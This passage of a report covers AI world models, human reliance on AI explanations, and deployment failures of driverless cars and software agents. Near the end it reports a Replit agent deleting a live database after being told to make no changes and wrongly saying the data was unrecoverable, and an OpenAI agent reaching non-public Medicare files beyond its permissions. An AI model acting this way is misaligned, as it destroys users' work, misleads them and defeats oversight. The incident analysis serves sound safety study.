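| Working fixes, by hidden problem | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported figure but not the real outcome | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| The records suggest moving a control the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes | 2% | 6% | 0% |
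| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The GPT-6 models usually tested the right controls in the right direction, but in about half of their investigations they never tried a combination and dose that worked. Memory was part of the problem, because the agents normally saw only their own notes and the latest result. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the whole history, its success rate with a correct explanation rose from 41% to 56%.

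### Predicting the next state

An agent that cannot experiment freely has to predict what its actions will do. Training on text can teach this to some extent. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to predict the next word also gets practice in predicting what follows from an action.

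Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two fairly small language models, with seven and eight billion weights, to predict an environment's response from the history and the next action. For four text environments, including a simulated household, science experiments and an online shop, the models learned from records of GPT-4o's actions. For a fifth, which consists of single calls to software tools, they learned from a public dataset. The table shows how often the seven-billion-weight model's prediction matched the real response exactly. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only three examples.

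| Environment | Trained model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 77.0% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 73.1% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 49.1% |
| WebShop (online shop) | 79.1% | 56.7% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 48.9% | 0.0% |

The TextWorld figures are too low because a reply can be correct in different words. Errors can also add up over a series of predictions. If each prediction independently had a 79% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right less than 10% of the time.

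To test longer sequences, Li and colleagues let agents act inside the predicted world and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They compared how often the replayed actions completed the task with how often the agents succeeded when they acted in the real environment from the start:

consistency ratio = success rate of replayed actions / success rate in the real environment.

The average ratio was 0.96 in the household, 0.91 in the science environment and 0.92 in the text adventures, but only 0.67 in the shop, mainly because the model could not predict what a search would return. With real search results to start from, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The ratio measures only whether tasks succeed, so a model could predict many details wrongly and still score well.

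The predictions helped agents, though often modestly. In the shop, an agent cannot undo a purchase. When agents could check the predicted result up to four times before buying, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61% to 65% and GPT-5's from 51% to 54%. When they could check up to 50 times, the gains shrank to one percentage point or less. Agents trained on 1,000 successful runs in the predicted science environment did as well as agents trained on 1,000 real ones.

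How well a model predicted depended on which agents' behaviour it was trained on. A model trained only on GPT-4o's actions in the science environment had a consistency ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which did things that GPT-4o rarely did. Training on the same number of runs from four agents raised this to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four. But the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of them, fell from 0.87 to 0.75. The taxi networks trained only on the shortest routes had a similar weakness. This weakness matters for safety because competent agents' runs contain few of the mistakes that a check is supposed to catch.

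### Foreseeing side effects

An agent needs to predict whether an action will cause harm as well as whether it will achieve its goal. The second part of *ACED* includes decisions that test this, in which an agent must choose an intervention that improves one outcome without harming a protected one. For example, it may have to find a treatment that works without hurting a particular group. The agent can collect data and run experiments, but it has only four turns. The researchers know the full causal model, so they can calculate whether the choice does harm.

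These decisions were the hardest in the test in every agent setup. Across all the decisions and questions about causes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored as high as 94%, while GPT-6 Astra scored between 41% and 77% depending on the setup. GPT-6 Astra was nevertheless the best at repairs, so skill in one kind of causal task did not carry over to the other.

Even in these decisions, foresight is easier than usual because the task names the outcome to protect. A person who asks an agent to free up disk space does not list every file it must keep. The repair task in which a treatment harms one subgroup is closer to such a request, because the agent has to discover the harm. Claude Opus 5.5 found the right policy for the subgroups in three of its 60 attempts, but missed the second cause in all three. The low scores on that task therefore reflect both difficulties, not only how often agents overlook harm.

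### High scores and unfamiliar settings

A hospital can conclude from a 95% score on CLadder that the model can usually answer when someone has supplied the relevant causes and numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such questions leave out a judgement people often have to make about whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion at all. The pneumonia records did not include intensive care, and a model could calculate its effect perfectly once someone mentioned it but still fail to identify it as missing.

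Unfamiliar settings also differ in what is new about them. Li and colleagues found that agents did about as well in the predicted household as in the real one, even when the rooms and layouts were new. Drawers and lamps still worked as before, though. A new ward with the same diseases and treatments would be a similar change. A new treatment would change the rules themselves, and accuracy in the old setting is weak evidence of how accurate a model will be under new rules.

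*ACED* is closer to the second case, because its randomly assigned controls force an agent to learn each system from scratch. A high score would be good evidence that an agent can investigate something new if it can experiment. Agents in *ACED* can test each idea on 400 fresh units without risk, but a hospital cannot do that with patients. Before relying on a model's predictions, the hospital could instead have it predict the effects of changes doctors already plan to make, then compare the predictions with what happens.

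## Studies of people who use AI explanations

A hospital that has tested a model's predictions would usually still leave the final decision to a doctor, who sees the model's advice and perhaps an explanation of it. To study whether explanations help, researchers have people make decisions with AI advice on cases where the right answer is known.

### Reliance, trust and satisfaction

Studies of AI explanations should measure whether people accept the AI's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and an experiment can measure it only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but the study used only correct advice, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have made them more accurate.

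More agreement can improve decisions even if people get no better at telling good advice from bad. For yes-or-no questions,

accuracy = a × (share of correct advice accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected),

where a is the AI's own accuracy. Suppose people accept 80% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, and explanations raise both figures by 10 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises from 77% to 85%, though they would do better still by always agreeing. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 65%.

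Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that a single outcome is a poor test of whether someone was right to rely on advice. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get the same prediction, yet only one repays. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed the AI when it was more likely to be right than she was, and her own judgment when she was more likely to be right.

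Reported trust and satisfaction are different measures from accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people rated how well an AI had justified its wrong answers. The average rating was 2.8 out of 7 when the AI gave only an answer and 5.5 when it added an explanation. But people who saw the explanation got slightly fewer of those questions right, 17% compared with 22%.

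### Reviews and logic questions

Early studies often found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone, so they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good.

The study recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 in each group completed the task. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some groups saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

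On beer reviews, seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence raised people's scores from 82% to 89%, above the 84% the AI scored alone. When an explanation was added, people scored 88%. On every task, no type of explanation was significantly better than showing only the recommendation and confidence, even when one of the researchers picked the explanation's phrases by hand.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

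### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a flawed model. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

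The clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of those predictions came from a normal model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw saliency heatmaps of the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age.

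Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models by only 2.3 points, which could be chance (the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the flaw obvious and expected clinicians to notice it. The heatmaps showed the real flaw, so they failed for a different reason than an explanation that misrepresents the model would. But each clinician saw only three biased predictions in an online survey, and might have noticed the flaw after months of working with the same model.

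*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports a smaller study in which heatmaps also added little to good AI advice. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when shown an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when also shown a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### Combining 106 experiments

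Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared performance using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

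Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. It mattered much more whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, the AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at recognising fake hotel reviews. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

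They recommend that researchers focus less on explanations. That may go too far, because their average combines very different kinds of explanation and could hide a few that work. Their data also predate most research on explanations written by language models.

### Explanations written by language models

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers attributed to an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and half were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both.

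| Share of people who agreed with the AI | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews. Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction.

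Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers helped people by accident, because they contradicted themselves. In one, Theta put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

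*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made sources easier to use. Its 208 participants saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, and could open two pieces of evidence on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

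Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. They rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, but explanations made them less likely to check all the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. The evidence probably contributed much to the good results, but the experiment can't confirm this because every group had access to it.

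### Arguments on both sides, uncertainty and deciding first

Giving people the case against an answer as well as the case for it can also make them more critical. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most participants. Five groups of 25 people judged four correct and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1.

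| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that only arguments for and against made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a gap as large as the one between 54% and 47% would occur by chance roughly three times in ten even if arguments on both sides had no effect. They also say that chains of thought made people accept answers whether or not they were correct, but people who saw one accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Bansal and colleagues had tried highlighting evidence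 for both possible answers with a much larger group and found no significant improvement.

People's satisfaction with explanations in the study was sometimes misplaced. They said that the argument for an answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the chain of thought, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and only 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

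Stating uncertainty helps only if the figure is informative. Warren and colleagues' participants used 63% of the verdicts the AI was more than 50% certain of, and 47% of the others. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of correct and wrong verdicts at each level of certainty, so following the figure did not help. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted their AI's confidence to match how often it was right, which may be why that simple confidence figure was so hard to improve on.

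Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice, or making them wait for it, forces them to think about the problem themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues that tested such measures. People accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted correct advice less often. They did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might reject the most effective one.

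### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze. Highlighting the enthusiastic phrases in a film review does not let anyone verify that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

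Fok and Weld list 29 earlier comparisons. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, people using the AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing only the AI's recommendation and confidence was enough. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known, so an experiment that varies how much effort it takes to check the answer is better evidence.

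Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five such experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever its answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. It reduced this over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too. Over-reliance also fell when the route was easier to read, and when correct answers paid more.

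They explain this by comparing the effort of checking with its benefit. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents. Checking then gains at most 10 cents per answer on average, so it is worthwhile only if the person values the effort at less than that. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the gain is at most half a cent. By this reasoning, people will check an AI less as it becomes more accurate, and its remaining mistakes will be harder to catch.

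The account fits most of the other experiments. Bansal and colleagues' participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted phrases could save them little work. Theta's contradiction about Brazil was easy to check because both numbers were in the explanation. Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened all of it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants had to follow links, and 61% never opened a source. The sources still reduced agreement with wrong answers, which complicates the account.

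It also explains only part of what happened to the clinicians. A heatmap centred on a patient's bones is a reason to ignore the model, but it doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia, so the clinician still has to make the diagnosis. That would explain why heatmaps didn't make clinicians more accurate than they were without the model, but not why they became less accurate. Palod and colleagues' exam questions could be a counterexample, since most participants had no way to verify the answers. If a larger study confirmed that arguments on both sides help on such questions, explanations could be useful without making an answer checkable.

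Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, it matters more that people can check an explanation than that it is faithful. A route through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way. But many important decisions depend on future events, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will survive, which no explanation lets anyone verify in advance.

Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding individual cases and accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model. Developers on the pneumonia project found the asthma rule this way.

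## Failures and safety records of deployed systems

Some faults become apparent only after a system has done harm. An investigator then has to find out whether the system had a wrong picture of the situation or had the right picture but acted wrongly. If the action would have been sensible had the picture been true, the picture was at fault. Otherwise, the system's goals or rules were. Applying this test requires a record of what the system represented at the time, which self-driving cars usually keep and software agents often don't.

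### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

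| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along that lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
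| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough. But every time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. It then predicted her path from what was typical of the new category, so a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and an unknown object would stay where it was. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, because Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

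The car was 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Braking within the software's own limits (at most 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s³) would have stopped it in about 140 feet, so the car could have avoided her if the software's prediction had been correct.

By 1.2 seconds before impact the software's prediction was correct, but a second fault, in its rules for emergency braking, made it respond wrongly. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible. The car sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown and hit the woman at 39 mph.

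The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). It had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, a car with that braking active avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

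A correct prediction, an attentive operator or Volvo's automatic emergency braking could each have saved the pedestrian's life. The log can therefore establish that the world model failed, but not that this failure was the only cause. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Its cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash, but that experience had not made up for a situation missing from the design.

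### The pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision, and the car pulled over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

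The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical cause. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the firm found errors about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Together, these errors led the car to drive on when it should have made an emergency stop.

The Tempe software located the woman roughly but mispredicted where she would go. Cruise's software failed even as a world model in the weaker sense, a representation of the current state. This error seems partly to blame, since pulling over after a minor side collision is sensible when a stopped car would block traffic. But Cruise's rules also let a car move off after a collision before anyone had checked that nobody was under it. A rule to remain stopped whenever a person disappears from view close to the car would have protected the pedestrian in the Cruise case, even with an imperfect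 representation.

After the crash, Cruise told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, without mentioning that it had dragged her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for this reason, as Cruise acknowledged. The chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct, and the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) summarises the firm's criticisms as a failure of leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality.

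None of this can have caused the injury, since it came later, but it matters because outsiders depend on a company's account of what its system did. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, which carried out the commissioned investigation, has both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. Both reports also leave out Cruise's safety engineering practices, so they explain what Cruise told officials more fully than why it put a car with this fault on the road. The engineer Dan Luu, who wrote detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks Cruise was probably more transparent than most major technology companies would be, which would mean that it stands out mainly because it was investigated.

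### Crash rates of driverless cars

Finding out whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers requires comparing their crash rates per mile, and two accidents are too few for that. The largest comparison comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The comparison covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

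| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human rates come from police reports and mileage in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human rate in the first row upwards. It does not adjust the human rates in the other two rows, which probably favours the human drivers. Waymo's figure in the last row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

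Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures were 88 and 169.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but an outside study broadly agrees with them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Their rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin,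 where the sample was small. The study does not depend on Waymo's choice of method, but it does rely on crashes and miles that Waymo reported.

Both comparisons use the average human driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, come from cities with almost no snow, and combine many versions of the software. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is below one per 100 million miles, by the calculation used earlier for rare failures.

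Waymo's safety record is not evidence that other companies' cars are safe. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, but it could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

Within these limits, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong, and a city could reasonably act on it without knowing how the software works. Alex John London makes the same argument for relying on results in medicine. The crash rates are much weaker evidence that the software has a good world model. A car that never speeds and has no drunk or distracted driver could crash less often than people do even if its model of traffic were worse than theirs.

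### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars were already programmed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, and this had not caused the problem before. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

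The new predictions set off the fault, but the rule that put clearing the way first was also wrong, because even a car that really is in a school bus's way must stay put while children may be crossing. The rule had been harmless only as long as the predictions didn't trigger it. Waymo corrected the priority in all affected cars by 17 November 2025 and declared a recall of the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, saying that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

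An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describe an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

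A bystander would have seen the same violation in both cases. Only the internal records show whether the cause was a human mistake or a bad prediction combined with a bad priority, and the two causes need different remedies.

NHTSA is now investigating whether the November 2025 update worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). The update may have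 been inadequate, or some of the later violations may have had other causes, as in January.

Two other recalls in 2026 show how much the cause can vary within one fleet. In April, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had modelled its surroundings well enough to respond correctly but failed to do so. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), also from NHTSA, concerns cars that could drive at speed through closed roadworks. Waymo plans to fix this by making the software detect when a car is in such a zone, which suggests that the car's model of its surroundings was incomplete.

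A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not affect the crash rates. In the terms of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, those rates are good evidence that Waymo's cars can keep one contract, to injure fewer people than human drivers do. But they provide no evidence on whether the cars will stop for school buses, a separate contract that parents may also reasonably care about.

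### A deleted database

Software agents can also do damage within seconds, and a supervisor has no equivalent of a steering wheel for taking control. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools write and run code. By his account, in posts on X, he had told the agent to make no more changes. It then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

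Explanation was the requirement that failed most clearly. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover in minutes. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of why it deleted the database. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in school, but it had used a different one. A language model could similarly cite panic because people often do after a blunder.

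It is much harder to tell whether the agent had a faulty world model, because Lemkin's posts show only what it did and wrote, which fits several explanations. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy or failed to foresee what its command would do. Or it may have predicted the result correctly and given too little weight to Lemkin's instruction. Its claim about recovery may have reflected a false belief about Replit's tools or may simply have been a likely-sounding answer.

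Replit could narrow down why the agent deleted the data by rerunning it many times in copies of the same project. In half of the runs, it would tell the agent clearly that the command would erase live data. If the deletions stopped in those runs, the agent had probably misjudged the command's effect. If they continued, the problem would lie in its goals or in how it treats instructions.

No experiment is needed to show that permission controls were missing. The agent was able to delete live data, and the only safeguard was an instruction in a conversation. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Separating the databases protects live data whichever explanation of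 the deletion is correct, so Replit could act before establishing the cause. It does not prevent other harm that an agent might fail to foresee, or false reports of what it has done.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was carrying out a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

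The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese then described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays within the government.

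These facts show what the agent did and what kind of task it had, but not why it went beyond what it was allowed to do. It may have misunderstood the situation and not represented the files as off limits, or it may have known they were and pursued the data anyway because of a fault in its goals. To find out which, investigators would need the agent's full record and repeated runs under altered conditions. Even its chain of thought might not settle the question, since models often leave out what influenced them.

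There is better evidence about the people and safeguards around the agent than about the agent's reasons. Any restrictions OpenAI and the portal had in place did not keep the agent out of non-public files. The three months of silence also show a failure of oversight or disclosure, but they reveal little about why the agent acted as it did, just as Cruise's incomplete statements revealed little about its car.

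### How incidents enter the record

The public knows about these cases because someone noticed, reported and investigated them, and each step leaves cases out. School buses in Austin carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing illegally, so violations there are unusually easy to count. NHTSA's first inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), began with media reports. On 12 January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car, and none of their drivers came under federal investigation.

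The law adds to this imbalance. Companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to NHTSA, while about half of all crashes between ordinary drivers go unreported, according to IIHS. When a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo informed the regulator the same day. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, although the child's injuries were minor. Comparing the number of reports would therefore make driverless cars look worse than they are. Counting a software company's incidents may make it look better than it is if it can choose which ones to disclose. A company that publishes all 10 of its failures would then look worse than one that publishes 5 out of 40.

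Incident reports are also misleading about causes, because they mostly cover cases in which every safeguard failed. Suppose a company makes 10,000 test drives, its software makes a dangerous mistake on 100 of them, and supervisors are inattentive 20% of the time. If attentive supervisors always prevent a crash and inattentive ones never do, there will be 20 crashes. All 20 reports will mention an inattentive supervisor, and none will mention the other 80 mistakes. A reader might conclude that the software is fairly safe and the supervisors are the problem. If the company removed the supervisors, crashes would rise to 100. The pneumonia records were misleading in the same way, because good care made asthma look less dangerous than it was.

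A single well-documented incident can prove that a kind of failure is possible, and the Tempe log also shows where in the software the failure arose. To estimate how often such failures happen, a company also needs records of the mistakes that people caught in time. Uber could collect some of these because its operators could mark on a tablet when they had taken over from the software and whether the situation had been critical.

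## Systems built on explicit knowledge and readable rules

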